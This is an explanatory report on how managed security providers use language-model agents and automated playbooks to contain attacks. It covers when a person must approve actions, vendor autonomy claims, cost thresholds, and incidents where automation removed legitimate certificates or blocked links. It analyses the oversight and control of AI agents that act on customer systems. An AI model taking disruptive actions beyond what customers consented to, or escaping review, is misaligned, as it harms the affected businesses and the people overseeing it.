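# Human review of automated remediation decisions in outsourced security operations

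## How does an outsourced security provider handle an alert, and what is now automated?

A managed security provider is a company that watches other organisations' computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. Such firms are called managed security service providers (MSSPs) or managed detection and response (MDR) providers; MDR providers usually promise to act on attacks as well as report them. Many customers buy the service because they cannot staff a night shift. Until recently, the provider's staff read the alerts, worked out what they meant and took countermeasures, with some help from scripts. Providers now give a growing share of this work to security agents, which are programs that investigate alerts and propose or carry out a response. These agents are often built on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

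That response may be containment, which stops an attack from spreading, for example by cutting a laptop off the network or locking an account. Or it may be remediation proper, which removes the threat and restores a safe state. "Automated remediation" here covers both. Human review means people checking these automated decisions, either before they take effect or afterwards, while someone can still reverse them. How much review happens depends first on how an alert moves through a provider.

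### Provider, customer and tools

The provider's staff work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives alerts, investigates them and responds. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual four tiers of staff. Tier 1 analysts, often juniors, sort incoming alerts and pass the serious ones to Tier 2, which investigates them in depth. Tier 3 handles major incidents and searches for intruders who have not triggered an alert. Tier 4 consists of managers.

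The customer owns the machines and accounts, and the provider holds credentials that let it isolate a laptop or end a user's session. The provider mostly lacks knowledge of the business, such as who is travelling this week, which unusual program the finance department bought last month, or which server must not stop on payday. An analyst at the provider can therefore switch off a machine without knowing what it is for.

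Analysts depend on three kinds of tool. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each laptop and server, records what happens there, and can stop a program or disconnect the machine from the network on command. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers records from firewalls, mail systems and sign-in services and raises an alert when the records match a rule. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform runs playbooks, which are scripted sequences of response steps.

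### One alert, from sign-in to report

In an invented but ordinary case, someone signs in at 23:40 on a Thursday to the Microsoft 365 account of an accountant at a 200-person manufacturer. The sign-in comes from a country where she has never worked, two hours after she last signed in from home. At midnight, her laptop starts running a program that no other machine in the company has ever run.

Detection was automated long before language models. A SIEM rule for "impossible travel" fires when one account logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time elapsed, and the EDR software flags the unknown program. The provider now has an alert from each tool.

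The next step is triage, which means deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs investigation or is urgent. A tier 1 analyst used to take each alert from a queue, look for duplicates and set a severity. Impossible-travel alerts suit automation because they often have an ordinary explanation, such as a private network connection that makes a user in Leeds appear to be in Frankfurt. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners, ten of them in managed SOCs, for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One, the security chief of an enterprise with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language-model application to triage impossible-travel alerts. Hovor, in *Sophos AI Agents*, describes a triage agent at the security company Sophos that extracts the users, machines and programs from a new detection, links it to related ones and assigns a severity. The severity determines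 whether an analyst looks at the case. For the accountant, the linking matters most because it shows that both alerts concern the same person.

Investigation used to take most of the time. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on fourteen months in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as tier 1 analysts. For a typical alert, the analyst checked an outside address against reputation services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, matched that machine's network address to a device name, and looked up the device's owner in another system. The systems were not connected, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and the final judgement took a small fraction of the time. An agent can run all of these lookups and hand over the results. In the accountant's case, it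 might also check whether the foreign session passed the second login factor, whether anyone has added a forwarding rule to her mailbox, and what launched the program on her laptop.

The alert then needs a verdict. An analyst used to close it as harmless, confirm it as an attack or pass it up a tier. An agent may now write the verdict with its reasons, and at some providers that verdict closes the case. A case closed as harmless without a person seeing the verdict is an auto-closed case, and if the verdict is wrong, nobody looks for the intruder.

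If the verdict is "attack", an analyst would contain it by ending the account's open sessions, locking the account and isolating the laptop, perhaps after calling the customer. The contract specifies which of these steps need a call first. An agent with the right permissions can take all of them in seconds. Remediation is slower and remains more manual. Software can quarantine the program (move it where it cannot run) and force a new password, but a person still has to decide whether to wipe the laptop, and the customer's own IT staff usually do the wiping.

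The last step is writing a report for the customer, which practitioners told Thurner and colleagues was tedious. One engineer at a managed provider first said that the firm was testing machine-written report text and was unsure whether the quality would satisfy customers. The engineer later said that the system was in production.

### Playbooks and agents

A playbook is a procedure written in code. For example, if an alert reports impossible travel, the IP address is on a blocklist, and the user is not on the list of travellers, the playbook ends the user's sessions and opens a ticket. The same input always produces the same steps, and anyone can read the playbook beforehand and list everything it could do to a customer's systems. Its weakness is that it covers only the cases its author foresaw, so the rest go to a person.

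An agent is given a goal, a set of tools and a description of the work, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. In the agent built by Banstola and colleagues, the language model identifies what information is still missing, calls a tool to get it, reads the result and repeats until it can write up the case. According to Hovor, Sophos divides this loop among three sub-agents. One plans the investigation, another runs the queries, and a third analyses the results, after which the plan may change. In the accountant's case, a playbook might check the foreign address and stop. An agent that found a forwarding rule dated 23:52 could go on to search every other mailbox in the company for the same rule, even though nobody had written that step down. The drawback is that nobody can list an agent's steps in advance, and two runs on the same alert may differ.

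The damage an agent can do therefore depends heavily on its tools. The university's agent could call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so a bad run wasted an investigation but changed nothing. A commercial agent that contains attacks must be able to make changes. Some providers split the work within one product, using a language model to investigate and fixed code to act. Customers can't tell which design they are getting from the word "agent" on a sales page.

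### Four deployments in 2026

Nearly everything outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies that sell them. Banstola and colleagues note that little documentation exists beyond marketing material on how commercial agents operate. The performance figures that follow are the companies' own, and nobody has published an independent check of them.

Help Net Security's *Critical Start expands MDR capabilities with multi-agent AI system* lists ten agents at the provider Critical Start, each with one job. The investigation agent recommends a verdict to an analyst. The response agent prepares an action that deterministic code then executes, and a person must authorise sensitive actions first. Critical Start says its analysts now need 10 minutes per investigation. Before any investigation begins, a registry of known-good behaviour removes about 99.8% of incoming events, and no person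 reviews these removals case by case. Some such filter is unavoidable, because no team could read a million events by hand. But only about 2,000 of those million events would get through, and requiring a person to authorise actions does not help against an attack hidden among the rest.

CyberProof brings in people at a similar point. Help Net Security's *CyberProof Agentic MXDR Service brings AI agents to managed detection and response* reports that playbooks and agents together handle "up to two-thirds" of investigations autonomously, while human experts validate critical risk decisions and receive the most complex cases. The two-thirds figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how many investigations are automated for the average customer.

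Sophos's accounts of its own service appear to conflict on whether analysts review every case. Hovor writes that analysts confirm the agents' findings and take action, and credits the triage agent with cutting alert noise by more than 60% and the investigation agent with cutting investigation time by up to 50%. But Sophos (2026) reports from twelve months of production data that AI closes 52% of its MDR cases from start to finish with no human intervention. The two accounts would be consistent if analysts confirm findings only in cases that triage has passed to them. Futurum's *Does Sophos’ Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?* supports this reading. It describes a mode for frequent, well-bounded cases, where people supervise and can step in ("human-on-the-loop"), and another for high-stakes decisions, which wait for an analyst ("human-in-the-loop").

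The 52% figure for closed cases does not separate harmless alerts that the software dismissed from attacks that it stopped, which carry different risks. Sophos also reports a time of 89 seconds from the creation of a case to a fully automated response, counting only cases that the AI has authority to resolve. In a brochure, Sophos counts the same 89 seconds from the alert, which comes earlier if a case takes any time to open. PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, based on a conversation with a Sophos security chief, says that the service may begin containment before the investigation is complete, by restricting a suspicious process or blocking a user's new sessions.

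Pondurance goes furthest in automating the response. Verdict reports that its system, Kanati, contains high-confidence threats by itself, isolating machines and restricting accounts, and sends less certain or more complex alerts to analysts. Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* describes how stolen accounts are handled in a package that costs less to staff and runs autonomously from detection to containment. Kanati can end all of a user's sessions, revoke the tokens that keep an intruder signed in, force the user to enrol again for multi-factor login where policy permits, and suspend the account until an analyst reviews it. It then notifies the customer by phone, email or ticket. The accountant could be locked out before anyone at her company or at Pondurance had read about it. Customers under regulatory restrictions on AI may opt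 out.

Pondurance has applied its headline figure of 90% to three different time intervals. In its launch post, Pondurance (2026) claims "90% faster threat analysis" based on "initial performance measurements". Pondurance's *Kanati Agentic SOC* promises customers that they will "respond 90% faster". The announcement of the autonomous package applies the figure to the time from detection to containment. None of the three claims comes with a baseline. The announcements also omit the share of high-confidence verdicts that turn out to be wrong, which a customer would need to know before letting the software act alone.

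The university researchers had nothing to sell, so their study is a useful yardstick. They estimated that their agent saved its heaviest users 30 to 50% of the time per ticket, compared with the analysts' own recollection of how long manual work took. Hovor's "up to 50%" is in a similar range. But the study covered one SOC, and its agent could not act on anything, so it provides little evidence about the speed of automated containment. Most security teams are also not near the providers' figures. ITPro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* reports on a survey by the network security firm ExtraHop in which 68% of detections still needed a person to resolve them. ExtraHop also sells products. Its respondents were security teams in general, so the result does not contradict Sophos's.

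### What outsourcing changes

An in-house analyst who sees the accountant's foreign sign-in may remember that she is at a trade fair, or can ask a colleague. The provider's analyst has only her name and a log entry. Futurum reports that Sophos's MDR service has 40,000 customers, and PCQuest reports more than 60,000. With either number, no analyst on a shift can know every customer.

Providers also have a financial reason to write detection rules that work across all their customers, because a rule written for one customer earns only that customer's fee. Help Net Security's *The MDR renewal question* reports that, as a result, providers send alerts from a customer's own rules back to that customer's team, and these can make up 10 to 30% of a large customer's alerts. It also reports that serious cases get a documented investigation while minor ones get a quick look, and that false alarms recur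 because the shared analysts never learn, for example, that a customer's engineers are testing a new remote-access tool this month. The article argues for AI products that compete with MDR services, so it may overemphasize their faults, but its explanation is plausible, and practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study complain of much the same gap.

They also show that using an agent does not by itself close the gap. One SOC manager described a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night fitted the pattern and the model had no information about the backup schedule. That was an in-house SOC, where the schedule was easy to get. A provider has to collect such facts from every customer and keep them current, and one engineer in the study said that many customers own security products that work badly together or are not fully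 installed.

With sharing, a provider that sees an attack on one customer from the accountant's foreign address at 22:00 can watch for that address at all the others by 22:05. Sharing also spreads errors, since a bad rule or a badly worded instruction to an agent can reach every customer at once.

### How fast intruders move

Providers justify automated containment mainly by the speed of attacks. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells EDR software and managed services, measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to other systems. It averaged 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes.

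In the accountant's case, an intruder who signed in at 23:40 and moved at the average speed would be moving to other systems by 00:09. According to the article on MDR renewals, a human investigation usually takes 30 to 60 minutes, so even an analyst who opened the alert the moment it fired would finish between 00:10 and 00:40, too late to stop the move. The late hour is realistic, since attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours in *Nowhere, man* (2026), Sophos' analysis of 661 cases that its responders handled. *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that Blackpoint Cyber, another provider, advertises an agent that contains stolen-login attacks in "as little as 21 seconds". That is the company's own best-case figure, but it shows that providers are competing on speed.

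Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median time between a first break-in and its hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in itself. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Kutscher's advice, which concerns triage more than containment, is to treat a routine malware alert as urgent because a more dangerous group may already have its tools in place.

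Other stages of an intrusion take much longer. In Sophos's cases, attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Windows service that controls a company's accounts and permissions, and about 79 hours to start taking data out. Median dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside before anyone notices, was three days in Sophos's cases and 14 days in Mandiant's, up from 11 the year before. Sophos found a median of two days among its monitored MDR customers and five among organisations that called in its incident responders. The difference favours having a provider, though the second group probably includes many organisations that called because they had noticed late, and the comparison doesn't show whether software or people noticed the intrusions. Responding within 89 seconds of opening a case does not shorten the time an intrusion goes without raising an alert, which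 can be two weeks.

The argument for speed is strong when an attack sets off an alarm early and then moves within the hour. Whether it justifies acting without a person depends on how much harm the action does if the alarm is false. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that delay was the greater risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automated actions were too risky altogether. The first analyst is surely right about the accountant at midnight, but the second has a better case when the machine is the payroll server.

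## Which actions may run before a person approves them?

Before acting on a customer's machine, a provider must conclude that the activity behind the alert is an attack and must have the customer's agreement to act. Either decision can come from a person when the alert arrives or from a rule written in advance. Providers call most of the resulting combinations "automated", so two services that both advertise automated containment may differ on whether a person reviews the alert before the machine goes offline.

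### Microsoft Defender's automation levels

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint is an EDR product that managed providers often operate for their customers. When it investigates an alert, it gives each piece of evidence, such as a file or a running program, one of three verdicts: malicious, suspicious or no threats found. The response then depends on the automation level set for each group of devices. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes five levels, and its *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* matches them with the verdicts.

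| Level | Malicious file | Suspicious file |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Defender acts at once | Waits for approval |
| Approval for core folders | Waits if the file is in an operating-system folder; otherwise Defender acts at once | Waits for approval |
| Approval for non-temporary folders | Defender acts at once only in temporary folders, such as downloads; otherwise waits | Waits for approval |
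| Approval for all folders | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |
| No automated response | No automated investigation runs | No automated investigation runs |

The two folder-based levels use a file's location to estimate roughly how much damage a mistake would do. Removing a file from the Windows folder can stop a computer from starting, while wrongly removing a download is usually only a nuisance. But the location doesn't show what the computer is used for, and a harmless program in the downloads folder may be one the finance department urgently needs.

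Microsoft recommends full automation. It is the default for customers who joined on or after 16 August 2020 and have not defined device groups, and it is the only option in Defender for Business, the edition for smaller firms. For older customers, the original default required approval for all folders. Microsoft said it changed the default because customers had stayed at high risk while approvals were pending, and reported that fully automated customers had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed. That figure comes from the vendor, and part of the difference is nearly guaranteed, since malware stays in place when nobody approves its removal. It also doesn't count the harmless files that full automation removed by mistake.

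A person can undo many of these actions. An analyst can release a quarantined file on every affected device at once, and Microsoft marks both device isolation and restrictions on running code as reversible. Undoing an action restores the setting but does not reverse the effects it had in the meantime. If Defender kills a program, the user's unsaved work in it is lost, even if the program was not malicious.

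Microsoft's tools act automatically on a user with a verdict of "compromised", but by default they hold email deletions for approval, possibly because a single deletion can reach thousands of mailboxes.

The documentation is also changing. Microsoft (2026) announced that from early September, automated investigation on devices would no longer run separately or start on an analyst's command, because the always-on antivirus now does this work. The email tools are unchanged. According to Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), a managed provider's blog post, the five levels were still in Microsoft's documentation on 31 August, and Microsoft had not announced an end to the approval queue or the undo function. Microsoft also did not explain in the announcement how the levels apply to actions the antivirus takes by itself. A customer that relies on approvals should test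 which actions still wait for one.

### What customers agree to in advance

Microsoft's documents assign approvals to "your security operations team". With an outsourced SOC, that could mean the provider's analysts, who can judge the evidence, or the customer's IT staff, who know what the affected machine is used for.

Expel, an MDR provider, gets the customer's consent in advance. It calls isolating a machine an "auto remediation", although an analyst starts each one. In the company's example, an application server tries and fails several times to log in to two other servers, then connects to one of them and starts a program there. An Expel analyst confirms that an intruder is moving between machines. Expel's platform then checks the customer's preferences and finds the server in a group the customer has approved for isolation in this situation. The analyst triggers the isolation without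 having to call the customer first, and the EDR software cuts off all traffic except its own connection to the console and to Expel, so that the investigation can continue.

A customer's consent to automated remediation can be quite specific. The post *How Expel does automated security remediation* (Zafar and Duffy, 2022, updated by Expel in July 2026) lists machine isolation, account lockouts, file blocking and the removal of malicious email among the available actions. Customers choose which users and machines Expel may take offline immediately, and they can keep a "never block" list of files. They can also forbid Expel to isolate a critical server while allowing it to kill a malicious program on that server.

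Critical Insight's *Rapid Quarantine*, an opt-in service, offers three options for each asset or account: quarantine it immediately, ask the customer first, or contact the customer without quarantining it. A manufacturer might choose immediate quarantine for office laptops, approval first for its directors' accounts, and contact only for the computer that runs the production line. The last option still requires someone at the factory who can act when contacted.

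Pondurance's Kanati differs from both arrangements because it isolates machines on a high-confidence verdict without an analyst. A customer comparing these services needs to ask who judges the evidence and, separately, who consents to the action.

### A five-level scale for SOCs

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose a general scale of autonomy, modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

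- Level 0: analysts do everything by hand.
- Level 1: software ranks alerts and recommends actions, and analysts decide.
- Level 2: software prepares a response but waits for confirmation before critical steps, such as isolating an important server.
- Level 3: software removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates machines by itself, while analysts supervise and take the uncertain cases.
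- Level 4: software handles whole incidents, including recovery, and analysts audit it from time to time.

One product can operate at several levels. Under full automation, Defender is roughly at Level 3 for malicious files and Level 2 for suspicious ones.

Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for the appropriate degree of autonomy, A:

A = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

Complexity, risk and trust each run from 0 to 1, and the λs are weights. Trust combines the software's explainability, past performance and certainty. If both weights are 0.5, complexity is 0.4, risk is 0.8 and trust is 0.5, then A is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the bottom of Level 3. Raising trust to 0.9 increases A to 0.94, which is Level 4.

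If trust equals 1, the formula sets A to 1 whatever the risk, so software with a perfect trust score could shut down anything. The formula also has no term for the harm caused by delay, although speed is the main argument for automating containment. Fast-spreading ransomware and a dormant nuisance program would get the same value of A if they matched on the other three quantities.

The scale also leaves practical questions open. Mohsin and colleagues have Tier 2 analysts approve Level 1 containment but do not distinguish a provider's analysts from a customer's. Their definitions of the levels set no deadline for a response and no default action if none comes, and the article excludes governance from its scope. A provider that adopted the scale's terms would still have to decide which actions belong at each level.

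### Five criteria

The most obvious criterion is confidence in the verdict. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* is a sample runbook for security agents, not an industry standard. To isolate a machine, the automation needs a high-confidence EDR alert and more than ten "malicious" ratings for the suspect file in Google's threat database. To disable an account, it needs several high-confidence alerts about the user and behaviour that is unusual for that user, so the accountant's foreign sign-in alone would not be enough. Such criteria can easily stay vague. The runbook joins one of its isolation conditions to the others with "and/or", which a programmer would have to resolve before a machine could apply the rule.

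Some products act on much weaker evidence. In March 2026, Microsoft made generally available a feature that restricts accounts when their exposed credentials are at risk of misuse. Acting before an attack makes sense only if the restriction barely disrupts a user who was never in danger.

Reversing an action depends on people as well as software. An isolated laptop can be reconnected with one click, but only if someone with the right permissions is available. ServiceNow's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Default Settings* describes a setting that can require approval both for isolating a machine and for releasing it. Requiring approval for release protects against reconnecting an infected machine too soon, but it also keeps a wrongly isolated one offline for longer. Reversal is even harder if the automation has locked the account of the only administrator who could unlock the others.

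The number of users or machines affected matters because software can repeat one mistake quickly. Microsoft requires approval before an automated device investigation expands to ten or more devices because of the same file or other item. The blog jeffreyappel.nl describes a similar limit for email, where customers can switch on automatic deletion but groups of more than 10,000 messages still need a person's approval. Such limits stop a single wrong verdict from affecting a whole company, but they are crude, since ten laptops may matter less than one database.

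How critical an asset is depends on the business. In the sample runbook, action on a machine labeled "Production" or "High Value Asset" waits for an analyst even when all the evidence points to an attack. These labels are only as accurate as the customer's inventory. A forgotten desktop computer that prints all the shipping labels is unlikely to be marked as either.

The harm that delay can cause is a reason to act before a person approves. Expel isolates machines early when ransomware is spreading or an intruder is moving between systems, because every minute may add another machine to the clean-up. An unwanted browser extension can usually wait until morning for an analyst's review without harm.

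### When acting first costs less

Expected loss puts these criteria on one scale. Let p be the probability that the activity is malicious, D the extra loss from waiting for a person if it is malicious, and C the loss from acting if it is harmless.

Suppose for now that the reviewer always reaches the right answer. Acting at once costs nothing extra if the attack is real and C if it is not, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Waiting costs D if the attack is real and nothing if it is not, so its expected cost is pD. Acting at once is cheaper when

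pD > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + D).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. It falls when delay would do more harm and rises when a mistake would. Confidence affects p, the harm from waiting affects D, and the other three criteria mostly affect C.

Two examples with invented figures show how widely the thresholds can differ. Suppose wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $300 in lost work and a helpdesk call, while a delay during a real attack costs $20,000 because the intruder reaches other machines. The threshold is 300 / 20,300, or about 1.5%. Now suppose wrongly isolating a central login server costs $200,000 because nobody in the company can sign in, while waiting half an hour for approval during a real attack costs $100,000. The threshold is 200,000 / 300,000, or about 67%.

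An alert with a 30% chance of being real therefore justifies isolating the laptop immediately but asking a person before isolating the server. Mistakenly isolating the server costs more than six hundred times as much as mistakenly isolating the laptop, while a delay costs only five times as much.

There is usually a smaller step between isolating a machine and doing nothing. Suppose that killing one suspicious program on the login server costs 5,000 if the program is harmless and prevents 60,000 of the 100,000 loss if it is malicious. The threshold for killing it is then 5,000 / 65,000, or about 8%. Software could kill the program immediately and ask a person whether to isolate the server. Expel's option to kill programs on servers it is not allowed to isolate fits this reasoning.

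### Where the rule can mislead

The rule requires the probability p that a case is malicious, but security products supply scores. A score of 95% is a probability only if about 95 of every 100 cases with that score turn out to be malicious. A detector's accuracy is also easy to confuse with p. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious sign-ins and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one sign-in in a thousand is malicious, then among 100,000 sign-ins the detector flags 99 malicious ones and 999 harmless ones, so an alert has only a 9% chance of being real.

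WICPA's *Survey* (2026) reports a poll by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which 63% of practitioners described significant AI shortcomings in threat detection and response, up from 45% a year earlier. The poll did not measure calibration, but it gives customers reason to ask a provider to compare its scores with outcomes. Bad calibration does the most harm where the threshold is high. If a claimed 80% is really 50%, the decision for the laptop stays the same, because both figures are far above its 1.5% threshold. For the login server, the same error would lead the system to act when it should ask a person first.

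C depends on business context that providers mostly lack. *Assistive vs Automatic Remediation* (Simon, 2024), written for a vendor, describes the same gap in security tools. C also varies by date. Locking the payroll clerk's account does little harm on most days but a great deal on the day before wages go out.

Mistakes can also come all at once. At the laptop's threshold, the software would isolate about 67 harmless machines for every infected one. This is acceptable on cost, because 67 isolations at 300 each cost about as much as one delay. But if a faulty detection rule flags all 67 in the same hour, the office stops working and the bill is much larger than 67 times 300. This is a good reason to limit the number of actions even when each one passes the test.

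Finally, waiting helps only if the reviewer can tell real attacks from harmless activity. With a weak reviewer, an approval step can be worse than none, even for an expensive server. If the reviewer approves every request, the company suffers the delay and still gets the same wrongful isolations. If the reviewer approves isolation for half of the false alarms, waiting saves only half of C, and the login server's threshold drops from 67% to 50%. The threshold drops further if the reviewer also rejects requests that respond to real attacks.

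### Exception lists

Most organisations will write lists rather than calculate a threshold for every machine. The sample runbook keeps essential servers, such as those that handle logins, on a do-not-isolate list. It also protects critical service accounts, which programs use to run jobs such as backups. Disabling one can stop a process that nobody knew depended on it. Actions affecting executives on a separate list need approval from Tier 3 or management, and actions on any account with administrator rights need a person's approval.

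Servers and service accounts belong on lists of assets exempt from automated action because mistakes there cause serious disruption. The case for exempting executives is weaker. An intruder in a director's mailbox can send convincing payment instructions, so waiting for approval may do more harm than locking the director out. Ending the director's open sessions and requiring a new login would often be a better compromise than leaving the account alone.

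The exceptions also cover the assets that intruders most want. In Expel's example, the attacker used a service account to move between servers. An entry that only forbids an action gives such an attacker more time, so each entry should also name a smaller action the provider may take and a person it can reach at any hour. The customer has to keep the list current, and the runbook suggests reviewing it every quarter. If a language-model agent proposes the actions, the list should be built into the code that carries them out, so that the agent cannot overlook it.

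### When nobody answers at 3 a.m.

In Defender, a pending action expires after seven days, and Microsoft treats the expiry as a rejection. Everywan points out that if a customer joined before August 2020 and never changed the settings, Defender may have been proposing removals for years, with each one expiring after a week because nobody approved it. When the SOC is outsourced, the provider and the customer may each assume that the other is reviewing pending actions.

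Treating silence as "no" is reasonable for a doubtful file that can wait, but the cost rule shows that it is a poor default for an attack in progress. The login server's D of 100,000 assumed an answer within half an hour. If it becomes clear that nobody will answer until eight in the morning, D might be 2,000,000 (also an invented figure), and the threshold falls from 67% to about 9%. An alert with a 50% chance of being real, which justified only a phone call at three o'clock, would then justify isolating the server at half past three if the call is still unanswered.

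The default action when nobody answers should depend on the asset and on the harm a delay would cause, and the customer should choose it before the first alert. A workable sequence would start with a smaller action, such as killing the program or ending the user's sessions, while the provider calls the first contact. After ten or fifteen minutes without an answer, the provider would call a second contact. If that fails too, an analyst at the provider would take the action the customer has agreed to for this situation, or leave the machine running if the customer has accepted that risk in advance. The customer may have good reasons to leave it running, for example if it controls a furnace, and the provider then needs the number of someone on site.

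The sample runbook creates a high-priority task for an analyst when a production machine needs isolating, but it doesn't set a deadline or name a substitute.

### How much autonomy organisations allow

Surveys suggest that most organisations still want a person to approve actions. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) found that 14% of respondents let AI act independently in their SOC, including taking some remediation actions. Another 70% let it act with human approval, 13% let it only recommend, and 2% gave it no role in decisions. Darktrace sells security software that acts autonomously, so this is a vendor's survey. It covered 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025, most of them in leadership positions.

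Among chief information security officers, 18% said their AI acted independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suggests that leaders overestimate what their organisations have deployed, which is plausible because analysts work with the tools every day. But the survey didn't match executives with analysts from the same company, and only 8% of its respondents were operators, analysts or incident responders.

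Although 89% of respondents said they had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, 74% were limiting the AI's autonomy until explainability improved. These answers are hard to reconcile, but respondents may be able to read the AI's explanations without yet trusting them enough to let it act.

The 14% probably understates how much software already does without approval. Full automation has been the default for new Microsoft Defender customers since 2020, and security managers may not think of antivirus software that quarantines files automatically as AI acting independently. The figure also describes what organisations permit in their own SOCs. In the same survey, 85% preferred to obtain new SOC capabilities as a managed service, so a provider's default settings may determine which actions run without approval for many organisations.

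## How does automated remediation damage a customer's systems?

After Microsoft released an update for Defender on 30 April 2026, Defender began removing two genuine certificates that Windows uses to decide which websites and programs to trust. The action was an ordinary quarantine, which providers and customers tend to treat as safe to automate.

### Two root certificates quarantined as a trojan

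A digital certificate lets a website or software publisher prove its identity. Windows checks a certificate by following a chain of signatures to a root certificate, which belongs to a certificate company and is stored in a list of trusted roots on each computer. If the root is missing from that list, Windows may reject everything that depends on it, even though the websites and programs have not changed.

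Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team identifies the two certificates as "DigiCert Assured ID Root CA" and "DigiCert Trusted Root G4" in *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* (2026). The update added a detection for a trojan that Microsoft called Cerdigent, and the detection matched the entries that hold these certificates in the Windows registry, a database of settings. Defender rated the entries as high-severity malware and quarantined them, as it would any trojan. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that the detection matched the certificates' hashes (digital fingerprints) and that virtually every Windows computer has both certificates. The detection therefore produces the same false positive wherever Defender applies it to these certificates.

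*Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026), DigiCert's own statement, says that Microsoft confirmed an error in its detection logic and that nobody had compromised the certificates. The cause of the error is less clear. Researchers cited in iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) suspected a connection with an earlier theft, in which an attacker sent a DigiCert employee malware disguised as a customer's screenshot. The stolen codes were used to issue 60 certificates for signing software, and criminals signed malware with some of them, but the two root certificates were not involved. If the researchers are right, Microsoft meant to block a few bad certificates and flagged the roots instead. But one of them, Florian Roth, pointed out that the last revocation in that incident was on 17 April, more than ten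 days before the faulty update, and wondered what the detection was meant to do.

A later update, version 1.449.430.0, corrected the detection and restored the certificates. Most computers needed nothing else, but according to Notebookcheck, organisations that restrict updates had to check manually that the certificates were back.

Nobody has published a count of the computers that lost certificates or of the connections that failed as a result. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, writes that certificates were removed "in some cases", while Notebookcheck describes widespread disruption. The most lasting harm on record came from people acting on the false alert. SC Media reports that some users reinstalled their operating systems, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Defender Flags DigiCert Certificates as Malware* reports that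 some organisations treated the alerts as active infections. Microsoft's correction could restore certificates, but by then some users had already spent time rebuilding healthy computers.

An approval step would have delayed the removal but probably not prevented it, because the request would have shown a severe trojan with a plausible name, reported by a product that is usually right. Looking up the fingerprint would have revealed DigiCert's name, but an analyst with forty other requests waiting might well have approved the removal without checking. Microsoft was much better placed to catch the error, because testing the update on almost any ordinary Windows computer should have exposed it.

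### Blocked Google links and a blocked driver

TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports that on 2 September 2026, Microsoft's Safe Links classified Google search links in emails and Teams messages as malicious and blocked them for about seven and a half hours. Safe Links is part of Defender for Office 365, and it rewrites the links in incoming email and checks each one when somebody clicks on it. Microsoft attributed the incident to "inaccurate" behaviour in its threat detection. It has not said how many customers were affected, but it filed the incident as an advisory, a category it typically uses for faults of limited scope.

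Any user could see that a Google search was not an attack, but the news site BleepingComputer reports that copying a link and pasting it into a browser did not get around the warning. Microsoft had to fix the problem, and the links worked again once its correction had spread through the service. Reports disagree on the timing. TechSpot reports that Microsoft marked the problem as resolved at 10:17 UTC, while BleepingComputer reports that Microsoft acknowledged it at 10:30 UTC.

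Microsoft also warned administrators that the blocks might create alerts and incidents in the Defender portal and in Sentinel, its SIEM platform. Such alerts matter more to a managed provider than the blocked links do, because a security agent that takes its cases from Sentinel could receive a report that an employee clicked on a malicious link and end that employee's sessions. Neither account describes this happening in September. But when one product acts on another's alerts, a false alarm can lead to a second action that was not part of the first product's response, and correcting the link classification does not sign the employee back in.

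Software can also do damage when its verdict is correct. iTnews reports that Windows updates released from 14 April 2026 added vulnerable versions of a driver, psmounterex.sys, to a list of software that Windows blocks from loading. A 2023 advisory had rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10. But several backup products, including Macrium Reflect, Acronis Cyber Protect Cloud and NinjaOne Backup, used the driver to open backup images. After the update, some customers could no longer open those images as drives, and browsing or restoring from them could time out.

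A second opinion on the driver would have confirmed that it was dangerous, but somebody also needed to ask what would stop working without it. The person most likely to know was whoever ran the backups, at the customer or its IT provider. A company that backs up its files every night but rarely restores them might not have noticed the problem until it needed them.

### The Entra lockouts

Microsoft Entra ID checks users' identities when they sign in to Microsoft 365 and many other business applications. On the Saturday morning of Easter weekend in April 2025, it locked people at many organisations out of their accounts after flagging their credentials as leaked. Microsoft attributed the lockouts to a clean-up that went wrong.

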